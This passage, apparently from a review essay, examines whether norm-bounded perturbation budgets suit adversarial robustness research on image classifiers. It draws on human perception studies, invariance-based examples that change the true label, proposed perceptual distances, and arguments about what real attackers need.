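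Sen and colleagues also had a neat way to test every value of p at once. They altered exactly 288 red values in the cat photograph, each by the same amount a. The size of such a change is

$$\|\delta\|_p = a\cdot 288^{1/p}$$

wherever the 288 values are. Any ℓp norm therefore predicts that people will notice the change at the same a. The median participant noticed it at 37 when the pixels were around the cat's eyes and at 62 when they were scattered, so no choice of p fits. The ℓ3 norm, which hardly anyone in the field uses, came closest of all the measures they tried. The experiment made detection easy, since participants watched the change grow and could return to the original. Someone who saw only the finished picture would probably miss more.

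More recent studies put 8/255 near the limit of what people can detect in a direct comparison. In *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025), 26 volunteers compared original and altered photographs of faces side by side and said which one was altered or that the two were the same. They identified the altered photograph 60.8% of the time at 8/255 and 88.3% of the time at 16/255.

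Visibility also depends on the attack, and can differ greatly under the same budget. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) reports a study in which ten people each looked at 40 images from four attacks, all with an ℓ∞ budget of 16, and picked the 20 that seemed most altered. They picked 84% of the images from one attack, 54% from another and about 30% from each of the remaining two. Because participants had to pick half of the images, these percentages rank the attacks but do not show how many changes a person would notice unprompted.

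### People respond to adversarial perturbations too

Adversarial examples became famous because they change a network's answer while a person notices nothing. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested whether people are also affected. They added a layer to ten networks to imitate how the eye blurs things away from the center of gaze, then designed perturbations to fool all ten at once. Thirty-eight people saw each image for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by flashes of random noise, and chose between two labels such as "cat" and "dog".

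The perturbations were deliberately visible, with an ℓ∞ size of 32/255. To check that people's mistakes weren't just due to added noise, the researchers also showed them images with only the perturbation flipped upside down, which barely affected the networks. People made more mistakes when the perturbation was the right way up. Of the 35 who did the cat-and-dog task, 29 were less accurate on adversarial images than on unaltered ones, and 22 were less accurate on them than on the flipped versions. In another test, neither of the available labels was correct. For example, an airplane altered toward "dog" appeared with the choices "cat" and "dog". People chose the targeted label more often than chance.

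With no time limit, people were generally not fooled. Elsayed and colleagues took this as evidence that the perturbations hadn't changed the true class, and so the hurried viewers had made mistakes. They also argued that imperceptibility can't be part of the definition of an adversarial example. If it were, nobody could make one for a person, because changing someone's answer means changing what they perceive.

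Several of the same researchers later removed the time limit and made the perturbations much smaller. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) showed people two altered copies of the same picture. In one experiment, people might see an omelet, with one copy altered toward "cat" and the other toward a different class, and be asked which looked more like a cat. Their choices leaned in the direction the networks predicted at every budget from 2/255 to 16/255.

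The effect was small. At 2/255, people agreed with the perturbation on 52% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing. A network that had not been used to make the perturbations agreed on 85.3% of trials. When people had to name what a single image showed, they made few errors even at 16/255. The experiments therefore support the assumption that such changes preserve the label, but count against the stronger belief that people are entirely insensitive to them. A perturbation can, however, sway a forced choice without anyone consciously noticing it.

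Researchers found a much larger effect when they changed the network used to design the perturbation. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) altered photographs of animals with an ℓ2 budget of 30, which allows a root-mean-square change of about 20/255 per channel value in a 224×224 color image. People saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose one of nine categories.

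Random changes of this size don't affect people's answers, and changes designed with an ordinary network had very little effect. But when the changes were designed with an adversarially trained network, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original category. When these changes were meant to steer people toward a particular category, participants picked it about 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Varying the viewing time between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference. *L-WISE* (2024) also designed perturbations with a robustly trained network, and these made images easier for people to categorize correctly.

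An attack on one network barely affects people's answers, while an attack on another, with the same norm and budget, changes most of them. The norm ball seemed safe partly because of which perturbations researchers had tried. Standard networks respond to patterns that mean nothing to people, so attacks on them exploit those patterns. A robustly trained network mostly ignores such patterns, so an attacker has to add something closer to a real feature of another animal.

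Robust training does not necessarily make a network categorize images as people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to create 1,008 pictures on which two robust classifiers confidently disagreed, then asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each classifier's label matched an individual's choice only 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, while the majority choice of the other participants matched it 85.0% to 86.8% of the time.

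The classifiers' average agreement with people had to be near 50%, because when two classifiers give opposite answers, a person must agree with exactly one of them. A fairer comparison uses 17 other robust models that played no part in making the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time on the same images. The experiment is about the categories that robust models learn. It doesn't test what people can see inside a norm ball, because the pictures were newly generated rather than made by small perturbations.

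### Proposed replacements

SSIM is the obvious candidate, since its designers built it to match human judgments of image quality. Sharif and colleagues found that it can give similar images low scores and different images high ones. The slightly rotated horse scored only 0.36 against its original, although the two look much alike. Two photographs of different animals scored 0.89, higher than the 0.77 for a photograph and a noisy copy of itself. Replacing the actor Judi Dench's face with Daniel Craig's gave 0.95.

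Combining measures doesn't necessarily help. If a change only has to pass one of two tests, the attacker can use every visible change that either test wrongly accepts. If it has to pass both, the threat model leaves out every invisible change that either test wrongly rejects. Sharif and colleagues also considered a separate threshold for each image, but without an automatic way to set it, a person would have to judge every image, which the norm ball was meant to avoid.

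Dropping the norm bound and relying on the attack to produce natural-looking images hasn't worked well either. *SCOOTER* (2025) collected more than 30,000 ratings of images from attacks without a norm bound, including some attacks whose inventors had described their changes as imperceptible. People easily told these images from authentic ones.

Learned perceptual distances use a neural network instead of a formula. The network turns each image into a list of features, and the distance between the lists is used to estimate how different the images look. DreamSim, a leading example, is fine-tuned on a large set of human similarity judgments. The weakness is that adversarial examples can fool this kind of network. Sharif and colleagues recalled that Goodfellow and colleagues had found adversarial examples especially disappointing because researchers were already using network features to approximate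 perceptual distance.

Sen and colleagues' data show the problem in Inception V3, a network they had not tuned on human judgments. For the macaw, a just-noticeable change to scattered red values moved the network's features by a median of 1.8. A just-noticeable adversarial perturbation, designed against the same network, moved them by 13.6, more than seven times as far, although people found the two changes equally hard to see.

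Learned distances also make attacks harder to compute. After each step, PGD has to return to the allowed set, which for an ℓ∞ ball only means clipping each value to its permitted range. According to *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, 2025), the set of images within a given DreamSim distance is not convex, so a straight line between two allowed images can leave the set. Attackers can then find the nearest allowed image only approximately, and this usually takes considerable computation. The paper adds that other researchers have successfully attacked all such learned distances.

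Their alternative, the projected displacement threat model, takes account of the direction of a change as well as its size. They call a direction unsafe if moving far enough along it changes the correct label. Nobody knows all the unsafe directions, so they estimate them from labeled training images. For an image x, every reference image x̃ from another class gives one unsafe direction u, the straight line from x to x̃. The threat of a perturbation δ is then

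$$d_{\mathrm{PD}}(x,\delta)=\max_{\tilde x}\ \frac{\max(\langle\delta,u\rangle,\,0)}{\tfrac12\,\|\tilde x-x\|_2},\qquad u=\frac{\tilde x-x}{\|\tilde x-x\|_2}$$

The product ⟨δ, u⟩ is how far δ moves the image toward x̃. Dividing by half the distance to x̃ makes the threat equal 1 when the image has moved halfway there. The outer maximum selects the reference image toward which δ moves the image the largest fraction of the way.

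Suppose an image has only two values, (0, 0), and the only reference image from another class is (1, 0). The perturbation (0.5, 0) moves the image halfway to the reference and has a threat of 1. The perturbations (0, 0.5) and (−0.5, 0) have a threat of 0, because the first moves the image sideways and the second moves it away from the reference. All three perturbations have the same size in every ℓp norm.

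The set of perturbations below a given threat is convex, which lets researchers adapt existing attacks to it. Computing the threat requires no pretrained network, but it requires labeled data and some choices made by rule of thumb. Muthukumar and colleagues used 50 reference images per class, which gives 49,950 unsafe directions for each image in ImageNet, a large photograph collection with 1,000 classes. They also chose the factor of one half by hand. Without it, a perturbation could move an image almost all the way to a photograph of another class and still have a threat below 1.

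They tested the measure on 5,000 ImageNet photographs with 30 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur, compression and fog, at five levels of severity. They treated all of these corruptions as safe, and treated replacing a photograph with one from a different class as unsafe. Many corruptions changed a photograph as much in ℓ∞ as replacing it did, so any ℓ∞ threshold that excluded the replacements also excluded many harmless corruptions. One photograph of a rose hip was still recognizable after noise, motion blur or a change in color saturation, each with an ℓ∞ size of 240/255. With either projected displacement or DreamSim, a threshold could exclude the replacements and still admit most of the corruptions. Projected displacement assigned high threat scores to severe fog, frost and similar effects, which can hide most of what the picture shows.

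This measure is meant to capture directly whether a perturbation preserves the label, not whether people can see it. Heavy blur, for example, is obvious to anyone, but its threat can be low because the object is still recognizable. Swapping in an entire photograph is an unsafe change that is easy to detect, but smaller unsafe changes are harder. The progress ⟨δ, u⟩ can never exceed the ℓ2 length of δ, so any perturbation shorter than half the distance to the nearest reference image has a threat below 1, whatever it depicts. If that image is more than 60 away, a threshold of 1 allows every perturbation with an ℓ2 length of 30, including the ones that Gaziv and colleagues used to change about 90% of people's answers.

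## Perturbations within the budget that change the correct label

At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same gray square, so the assumption that no change within the budget alters the correct label fails completely. Carlini and colleagues pointed out that no classifier can do better than random guessing at this budget. A classifier gives the gray square a single label, such as "frog", and the evaluation counts an error for every image whose original label was different. On CIFAR-10, which has ten equally common classes, robust accuracy therefore cannot exceed 10%.

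A milder conflict arises when the balls around two images with different labels overlap, as those around some MNIST digits do at a budget of 0.4. This conflict is detectable because it prevents any model from reaching 100% robust accuracy. The test can't detect a change in the correct label at a point that lies in only one ball. A model that gives that point the original image's label passes, and only a person looking at the image would know that the model is wrong.

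### Too sensitive and too invariant

*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) introduced the name "invariance-based adversarial examples" for inputs whose correct label has changed although the model's output has not. These examples show that a model ignores changes that matter, whereas ordinary adversarial examples show that it is too sensitive to irrelevant ones.

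Jacobsen and colleagues made their images with an invertible network, which can run backward to recover an image from its output. The network turns a photograph into a long list of numbers, and only 1,000 of these, one per ImageNet class, determine the label. They combined those 1,000 numbers from one photograph with the rest from another, then ran the network backward. The result looked like the second photograph, but the network gave it exactly the same probabilities for all 1,000 classes as the first. The network was about as accurate as common designs, and a similar attack worked on an ordinary network.

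They blamed the usual training loss, which doesn't reward a network for using more evidence than it needs. In one test, they added a single pixel to each MNIST image, whose position indicated the digit's class. A standard network made no errors with the pixel present, but it had learned to ignore the digit itself and misclassified 73.8% of the images when the pixel was removed.

These changes had no size limit. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, added one, because otherwise an attacker who starts with an 8 can simply present some other digit that the model happens to mistake for an 8. For a correctly classified image x, their version requires

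$$f(x^*)=f(x),\qquad o(x^*)\neq o(x),\qquad o(x^*)\neq\bot,\qquad \|x^*-x\|\le\varepsilon$$

where o is the oracle and ⊥ stands for an image that people cannot label at all. The gray square therefore doesn't count. The altered image has to show something else.

### Turning one digit into another

Tramèr and colleagues built one set of images and used it against every model. This was possible because the hard part is to change what people see, which doesn't depend on the model. They worked on MNIST as follows:

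1. Take a test digit, such as an 8, and collect the training digits that belong to other classes.
2. Make many copies of each by rotating it up to 20 degrees, shifting it up to 6 pixels, and slanting or resizing it. A 3 treated in this way is still a 3.
3. Find the copy that lies closest to the 8.
4. Change the 8 only part of the way toward that copy.
5. Ask people what digit they see.

For ℓ∞, the algorithm moves each pixel at most ε toward its value in the other digit. For ℓ0, it groups the pixels that differ strongly into regions, tries every combination of regions, and uses an image generator to pick the combination that looks most like the new digit. This procedure halved the number of changed pixels on average, and the successful examples changed about 26 of the 784 pixels.

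One of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand, in an image editor that enforced the limit. Forty people then labeled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of the people agreed on a new label.

| Attack | Digits that people read as a different digit |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| ℓ0, automated | 55% |
| ℓ∞ at 0.3, automated | 21% |
| ℓ∞ at 0.3, by hand | 26% |
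| ℓ∞ at 0.4, automated | 37% |
| ℓ∞ at 0.4, by hand | 88% |

At a budget of 0.4, the ball around most digits contains a readable digit of another class. All these rates are lower bounds, and the gap between 37% and 88% shows how much the automated attack missed.

Perturbations within 0.3, the budget that Mądry and colleagues used, can change the correct label of at least a quarter of the digits. This counts against the argument that large budgets are acceptable on MNIST because each pixel is either ink or no ink. People evidently don't read digits by rounding pixels to black or white. A faint gray line in the right place probably looks to them like part of the digit, especially when a line elsewhere has faded.

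### What happens to robust models

Tramèr and colleagues then tested models on the examples that had changed people's answers, and counted a model as right if it gave the new label. At 0.3, an undefended network was right on 33% of them, and the adversarially trained network from Mądry and colleagues was right on none. At 0.4, the undefended network was right on 51%, and Binary-ABS, a defense with a reported robust accuracy of 60% at that budget, was right on 8%. Only about a fifth of the 100 automated examples at 0.3 had changed people's answers, so the samples are small, but every robust model did worse than the undefended one.

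They also trained a series of models at different budgets. The larger the training budget, the less often the model agreed with people, and even a model trained at 0.1 did worse than an undefended one. Training also did harm at perturbation sizes where it no longer protected the model. A model trained at 0.2 got only 6% of digits right under ordinary attacks at 0.3, yet it was more vulnerable than an undefended model to invariance examples of that size. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) had reported the same general pattern a year earlier. For photographs, *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* (2023) found that robust models can remain highly confident in one class across much of the space between a picture and two unrelated ones, far outside the ball used in training.

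The most telling case is a model certified to classify at least 87% of MNIST test digits correctly under any ℓ∞ perturbation of up to 0.4. On the 100 automated examples at that budget, the model gave the original label 96% of the time but matched people's labels only 63% of the time (the paper's introduction gives 60%). On the 50 handmade examples, it matched people's labels 12% of the time, about the same as guessing among ten digits.

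People changed their answer on 37% of the automated examples and 88% of the handmade ones, so a model that never changes its answer will agree with them on 63% and 12%. Nobody had to attack this model to get these figures. The proof correctly establishes that the model's output stays constant, but that output is wrong on the images where people changed their answer.

Tramèr and colleagues attribute a model's ability to ignore so much and still read ordinary digits correctly to how tidy the data is. MNIST digits are centered and straightened, so a crude feature can predict the dataset's labels even if it has little to do with what makes a digit a 3 or an 8. For example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign of an 8 in MNIST, and it remains one after ℓ∞ changes of 0.4.

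They used a made-up task to prove that this can happen. The correct label is the sign of one value, which is always 0.5 or −0.5. A second value, always 1 or −1, has the same sign as the label in nearly all of the collected data. A model that reads only the second value has almost perfect robust accuracy at a budget of 0.99, because no allowed change can flip that value's sign. But the budget also allows a change of slightly more than 0.5 to the first value, which flips the correct label, so an attacker can make the model wrong on every input. Training on rotated and shifted digits, which breaks up such coincidences, made the MNIST models agree with people more often, but those trained at large budgets still did worse than an undefended model.

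### Why no single budget fits

How large a budget an image can tolerate depends on the size of the smallest perturbation that turns it into something else:

$$\varepsilon^*(x)=\min\{\|\delta\| : o(x+\delta)\notin\{y,\bot\}\}$$

If the budget ε is at least ε\*(x), the distance from x to the nearest image with a different correct label, then the ball of radius ε around x contains such an image. This distance varies from image to image, and even for a single image there may be no good choice of budget.

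Suppose an image has only two values, ink and background, and the correct label is "dark" if the ink exceeds 0.5 and "light" otherwise, whatever the background. Take the image (0.3, 0), whose label is "light". An ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 excludes (0.3, 1), which is also "light", so a model could pass the test and still be fooled by the background. A budget of 0.3 includes (0.6, 0), which is "dark", but the test counts "light" as correct. A classifier that applied the true rule would therefore fail the test on (0.3, 0), even though it labels every possible image correctly. Any budget large enough to cover all the harmless changes to the background will also cover changes to the ink that change the label.

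Tramèr and colleagues called the underlying problem distance-oracle misalignment. A distance is aligned with the oracle if every image is closer to all images with the same label than to any image with a different one:

$$o(x_1)=o(x)\neq o(x_2)\;\Rightarrow\; d(x,x_1)<d(x,x_2)$$

Two perturbations with the same norm can differ in whether they change the correct label. In one example, a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of 19 replaces a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, while random noise of the same length is imperceptible. A model that treats all perturbations of that length alike must either change its prediction in response to the noise or fail to recognize the pineapple. The same problem arises with any photograph of a small object, because covering the object takes only a small ℓ2 change.

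A budget that is too large is worse for the norm-bounded threat model than one that is too small. If the budget is too large, no model can both pass the test and be right, whereas a small budget only leaves some behavior untested. This is a reason to err on the small side, though doing so can leave a lot untested. The four classifiers that Reznik and colleagues used to make their pictures had all gone through adversarial training at 4/255, and they still disagreed with people about what many of the pictures showed.

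An aligned distance would solve the problem, but Tramèr and colleagues proved that building one is as hard as building a perfect classifier. Anyone with an aligned distance could build a perfect classifier by keeping one labeled example from each class and giving each new image the label of the nearest example. By the definition of alignment, the example from the image's own class is always the closest, so the label is always right. Ten labeled examples would be enough to classify every legible digit. Conversely, anyone with a perfect classifier can define an aligned distance by setting the distance between two images to 0 if the classifier gives them the same label and 1 if it doesn't.

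Alignment is an extremely demanding condition, since it requires a neat 4 to be closer to the most crooked 4 ever written than to any 9. Reusing the original label requires only that the correct label stay the same within a small radius, which can hold even for a badly misaligned norm if ε is small enough. The lemma therefore leaves room for norms with a small ε, and for imperfect distances that are much better than norms.

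### Smaller budgets on photographs

MNIST budgets are unusually large, and a budget of 0.3 is almost ten times the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only image dataset on which anyone had trained models to withstand large perturbations. They expected the same trade-off to appear on other datasets once models became robust enough, but their experiments don't show that the trade-off occurs at 8/255.

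Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, treated changes of up to 8/255 to CIFAR-10 images as label-preserving. They used sample images to illustrate that some attacks at 16/255 partly change what a picture shows and that many at 32/255 change it outright. Low-contrast pictures are easier to change. Ordinary adversarial training at 16/255 therefore teaches a model to label a frog altered to look partly like a deer as simply a frog. Raising the training budget from 8/255 to 16/255 cut accuracy on unaltered images by 5 to 16 percentage points across four methods, which Addepalli and colleagues attributed to this conflict between label and appearance.

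Their method trains the model to keep its answer when an altered picture probably still shows the original object. When the picture may no longer show that object, the training target is a blend of the model's answers for the original and for a more heavily altered copy. Because training uses the model's output in place of human judgment, the method works only as well as the model's answers match people's.

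Current practice is simpler. *SORA* (2026) lowers the budget to 3/255 for a set of grayscale tissue images, partly to avoid accidentally changing their correct labels, and keeps 8/255 for its other datasets because previous work used it.

Some evidence suggests that 8/255 is already too large a perturbation budget for some CIFAR-10 images. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained many robust models of different sizes and projected that robust accuracy would level off near 90% regardless of computing power. Their best model had a robust accuracy of 73.71% under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. To find out why accuracy would level off, three members of the team and the AI model GPT-4 labeled all 2,629 attacked test images that fooled this model.

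The three people got about 64% of the attacked images right on average. Assuming they would have recognized all 7,371 images that the model got right, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%, very close to the projected ceiling. The team judged 727 images invalid because too few of the four labelers could still identify the original object. For about 280 of these (39%), most of the people chose the same label as the model instead of the original one. Some of these images had apparently become clear pictures of something else. Excluding the invalid images raises the model's robust accuracy to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%.

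This is the best evidence available on labels at 8/255, but it comes from three people who knew the study's purpose. They also misread some of the unaltered versions, so a few of the 727 images may have been hard to recognize before the attack. On the other hand, AutoAttack is designed to fool the model, not people, and the team checked only one image per ball. An attack designed to change what people see might succeed more often.

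On MNIST, models were scored as correct when they kept the original label even though people had switched. The opposite error occurred on these 280 or so photographs, where the model changed its answer along with people and was scored as wrong. Label changes inside the ball can therefore make a robust model look better or worse than it is. They may also harm training, since Bartoldson and colleagues found preliminary signs that the attacks used in adversarial training produce invalid images too.

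Later work supports the same conclusion, though more weakly. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) describes two attacks within 8/255 on a strong defense. One made the model call a house a road, and the other made it call the sea a mountain. A lecture audience, choosing from a short list of labels, mostly agreed with the model. Two selected pictures are weak evidence, and people are easier to sway when they choose from a short list, as Veerabadran and colleagues' experiments showed. Gaziv and colleagues found a much larger effect on ImageNet photographs, but it required an ℓ2 budget ten times the one commonly used for training, so it doesn't show that the usual budget changes labels.

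### Keeping norms because similarity has no formula

Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, accept that a model's output should change when a perturbation changes what an input means. They still defend norms, arguing that nobody can write down a general definition of when two images mean the same thing. A second neural network could measure similarity instead, but an attacker could fool both networks together, and any certificate that relied on the second network would then be worthless. A norm is a crude measure of similarity, but its exact definition makes a proof possible.

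This argument starts from nearly the same fact as Tramèr and colleagues' lemma but reaches the opposite conclusion. It explains why researchers need a substitute for similarity of meaning, but it doesn't establish that a norm ball is a good one at any particular budget. Mangal and colleagues' own theorem makes the dependence on the budget explicit. They prove that the share of inputs on which a model is both correct and certified is a lower bound on its accuracy against any norm-bounded attacker, assuming that images with different labels are at least 2ε apart and that the correct label is constant within ε of every image in the data.

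They call these assumptions mild and cite evidence that the classes in real datasets are well separated. But separation isn't enough. Goodfellow found that MNIST digits other than the 1s meet the first condition at a budget of 0.3, yet people still read a quarter of the handmade examples at that budget as different digits.

Such perturbations reduce the guaranteed accuracy by at most q, the share of inputs for which some allowed perturbation changes the correct label. If we take Bartoldson and colleagues' 727 invalid images at face value, q is about 7% for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, so a certified accuracy of 60% would still guarantee about 53%. For MNIST at 0.4, q is at least 88% on the handmade sample, so a certified accuracy of 87% guarantees nothing.

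## Whether real attackers need their changes to go unnoticed

Many papers on defenses also justified small perturbations by arguing that an attack nobody notices is more dangerous than one people can see and stop. This claim about attackers is easy to confuse with label preservation, which evaluators need even when there is no attacker, because they can't mark the model's answer unless the correct label stays the same. Stealth matters only if someone, such as a guard, a moderator or a customer, might see the altered input and act on it.

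For stealth to justify the norm-bounded threat model, three things have to be true of a real attacker:

1. The attacker starts from a given input and cannot swap it for a different one.
2. Somebody will see the altered input and must not notice the change.
3. The attacker has no easier way to reach the same goal.

Attackers who can submit any input have no original to measure a distance from. If nobody will inspect the input, the perturbation budget is needlessly tight. Attackers will probably take an easier route if one exists, and a defense against small perturbations won't stop them. The security case for norm bounds also assumes that a change with a small norm will go unnoticed, which is only roughly true. Gilmer and colleagues argued that this case would be weak even if norms matched human vision perfectly.

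### Five kinds of attacker

They looked for a real product, service or system whose attackers would be in this position. To organize the search, they sorted attackers by who chooses the starting input and what the result has to look like or do. This gave five "action spaces", or sets of moves open to the attacker.

| Action space | Starting input | Limit on the attacker | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
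| Indistinguishable perturbation | Given | Nobody can tell the result from the original | None found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | Given | The original content survives | Pirated boxing match |
| Non-suspicious input | Attacker's choice | The result looks genuine | Disguise worn past guards |
| Content-constrained input | Attacker's choice | The result carries some content or function | Spam, malware |
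| Unconstrained input | Attacker's choice | None | Unlocking a stolen phone |

The viewers of the pirated boxing match are on the pirate's side, so the pirate doesn't need to hide the changes from them. Someone who posts intimate pictures to harass a person doesn't have viewers on their side, but can still alter the pictures visibly as long as they clearly show the victim.

Spammers often put their advertisement in an image that they design from scratch, so there is no original image to compare it with. Malware authors can use any program that runs and does its damage, and the sophisticated ones already encrypt the harmful part and randomize the code that decrypts it. At least two defense papers nevertheless assumed that a malware author would change only a few features of an existing malicious file.

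One of Gilmer and colleagues' better examples involves face recognition. A gang whose members are all banned from a building wants to get any one of them past the cameras, while guards watch for odd behavior. The gang can choose the member and the disguise, as long as the result looks like a real person with an uncovered face. The guards don't know what the banned people look like, so the disguise can differ from the wearer's own face by any amount.

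Other researchers had proposed a different scenario, where special glasses make the software mistake the wearer for an authorized person. But a guard at the door may compare the visitor with the picture the system brings up, so an attacker would do better with a prosthetic disguise that also fools the guard.

The same difficulty affects two other popular stories. In one, a forger alters a check so that the bank's software reads a larger amount than the one written on it. A teller who looks at the image will see the mismatch and reverse the payment, so ordinary forgery is more attractive. In the other, a driver alters a license plate so that traffic cameras misread it. The misreading may only lead to human review, whereas a spray that overexposes the photograph would make the plate unreadable to the reviewer too.

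People still judge an imperceptibly changed input correctly, so anyone who compares their own answer with the machine's can discover the attack. If nobody looks at the input, the attacker has no reason to hide the change. An attacker therefore benefits from hiding it mainly when someone sees the input but doesn't check the machine's answer against it.

The most common example is a stop sign that looks normal to people but that self-driving cars fail to recognize. An attacker could more easily cover the sign with a bag or knock it over, which requires no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. Carmakers have to plan for missing signs anyway, because wind blows them down. The best-known physical attack on stop signs made obvious changes to them. Carlini and colleagues later wrote in a footnote that real attackers may have little financial reason to harm self-driving cars.

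Gilmer and colleagues found no compelling example of an attack that required an indistinguishable change. They agreed that attackers often benefit from less noticeable changes, which let them deny what they did or keep using the attack for longer. But an attacker who can't succeed with an unnoticeable change can make a more visible one or start from a different input. Visibility is then one of several disadvantages the attacker weighs, much as it was in the older research on spam, and a fixed ε models that tradeoff poorly.

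Five researchers did this search in 2018, and they described their scenarios as sketches by people who didn't fully understand the systems involved. They also acknowledged that a realistic case might turn up later.

### Attacks that change nothing

The same paper describes a "test set attack", in which the attacker makes no change and simply hopes that the model will get an ordinary input wrong. The usual rules permit this, because a perturbation of zero is always within the budget. Its success rate on a single random input is the model's ordinary error rate e, and over n independent inputs the chance of at least one error is

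$$1-(1-e)^n$$

Many defenses raise a model's error rate on unaltered images, which makes the model less secure against an attacker who submits random images until it gets one wrong. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained to resist perturbations got 12.7% of unaltered images wrong, so an attacker who submits ten random images has a 74% chance of finding an error. The chance would be 40% against an undefended model with an error rate of 5%.

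People already do something like this for fun. Gilmer and colleagues collected posts from users of Not Hotdog, a phone app that judges whether a picture contains a hot dog. The users had fooled it with a granola bar, a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot dog costume, presumably without expertise in machine learning.

The attack only works for someone who doesn't care which input gets through. A pirate streaming tonight's match can't switch to a different video that the detector happens to miss. Repeated attempts may also be impossible, since a website can ban a user after the first forbidden upload. The attack is still a good criticism of the standard rules, because under those rules the attacker starts from a random input and any error counts as a success.

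Gilmer and colleagues concluded that designers should assume a defense makes a system less secure if it raises ordinary error. They reasoned that a classifier with errors in a larger volume of the input space should only be easier to attack.

Goodfellow, one of the five, disagreed, and the paper gives his view in its own subsection. He argued that the volume of errors is usually irrelevant, and that for security it matters more whether an attacker can find the errors easily and produce them repeatedly, and whether the same input fools many models. The fast gradient sign method makes one altered image from each original. Together these images have zero volume, yet they fooled an ordinary deep network on most MNIST digits.

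Another result in the paper helps his case. Gilmer and other collaborators had shown on an artificial dataset that an adversary could reliably find errors in a model that failed on fewer than one in 100 million random inputs.

Goodfellow also thought that researchers should weigh ordinary and robust accuracy by how often they expect an attacker. If attackers supply a share s of the inputs, a model with ordinary accuracy A and robust accuracy R has an overall accuracy of (1 − s)A + sR. A defended model (A₁, R₁) therefore beats an undefended one (A₀, R₀) when

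$$s>\frac{A_0-A_1}{(A_0-A_1)+(R_1-R_0)}$$

Suppose the undefended model scores 95% on ordinary images and 0% under attack. Mądry and colleagues' network scores 87.3% on ordinary images and at most 45.8% under attack, so it is the better choice only if attackers supply more than about 14% of the inputs. Goodfellow pointed to a published comparison of three models in which one defense was worth using only if attacks made up at least 7.1% of the inputs. The other defense was not the best choice at any share of attacks, although it was more robust than the undefended model and more accurate on ordinary images than the first defense.

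This is a good answer to the test set attack, but it doesn't support the stealth argument. The calculation covers only attackers who stay inside the norm ball. Cropping a video or putting a bag over a sign is also easy to discover and repeat, and robust accuracy within the ball is weak evidence of how well the model will handle such attacks.

### Motives other than security

Much of the early research made no claim about security. Szegedy and colleagues, for example, were studying how networks work. Gilmer and colleagues suggested that later researchers present their defenses as contributions to machine learning rather than security. In a footnote to that suggestion, Goodfellow called the study of small perturbations useful basic research that might later matter for security.

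In 2019, Carlini and colleagues gave three motives for studying adversarial robustness. One is to stop real attackers, such as people trying to get malware past a detector, explicit pictures past a filter or advertisements past an ad blocker. They wrote that these attackers may not need to keep their changes small, because altered malware only has to keep working and escape detection.

Another motive is to measure worst-case behavior. Suppose a system fails once in a billion random situations. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, so testers would almost always conclude that the system is safe. A deliberate search for failures can do much better. If a powerful adversary can't make the system fail, it is unlikely to fail by chance.

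The adversary in this case is only a search method, so its changes don't need to go unnoticed. But the search gives assurance only about the changes it covers. Fog, blur and a tilted camera can all move a photograph far outside an ℓ∞ ball of 8/255, so a model that passes every test within that ball could still fail in fog. Someone with this motive needs a set of changes that covers the conditions the system will be used in, so a norm ball is an odd choice.

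The remaining motive is to compare machines with people. Programs that match or beat people on ordinary images can do no better than random guessing after a perturbation that wouldn't mislead an uninformed person. Carlini and colleagues took this as a sign that machines and people make decisions in fundamentally different ways, and treated robustness as a measure of progress separate from accuracy. For this comparison, people may notice the change as long as they still give the right answer. The norm ball therefore works well when the budget is small enough to preserve the correct label.

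Carlini and colleagues argued that the reason for evaluating a model's robustness should determine how it is evaluated. Someone protecting a spam filter from outsiders with no access to the model needs a very different evaluation from someone who wants to know how badly a car's vision system can fail.

### What attackers have done

Evidence from working systems suggests that attackers often take easier routes. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argued that real attackers use simple tactics and that security staff have therefore given low priority to defenses against adversarial examples. When they presented the work in 2023, they said they had searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures and harms, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples.

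They also obtained data from a security company that uses a deep learning system to detect phishing pages, which imitate trusted websites to steal passwords. In July 2022, the system could not confidently classify some 9,000 pages and passed them to human experts. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. The researchers then examined 100 of the remaining pages that seemed designed to evade detection. The attackers had used simple methods such as cropping, masking and stretching logos, according to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025).

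Phishers care how a page looks because it has to convince the victim. But the victim doesn't have the genuine page to compare it with, so a stretched logo may go unnoticed even though it can be far from the original in any norm. This fits the "non-suspicious input" category in Gilmer and colleagues' table.

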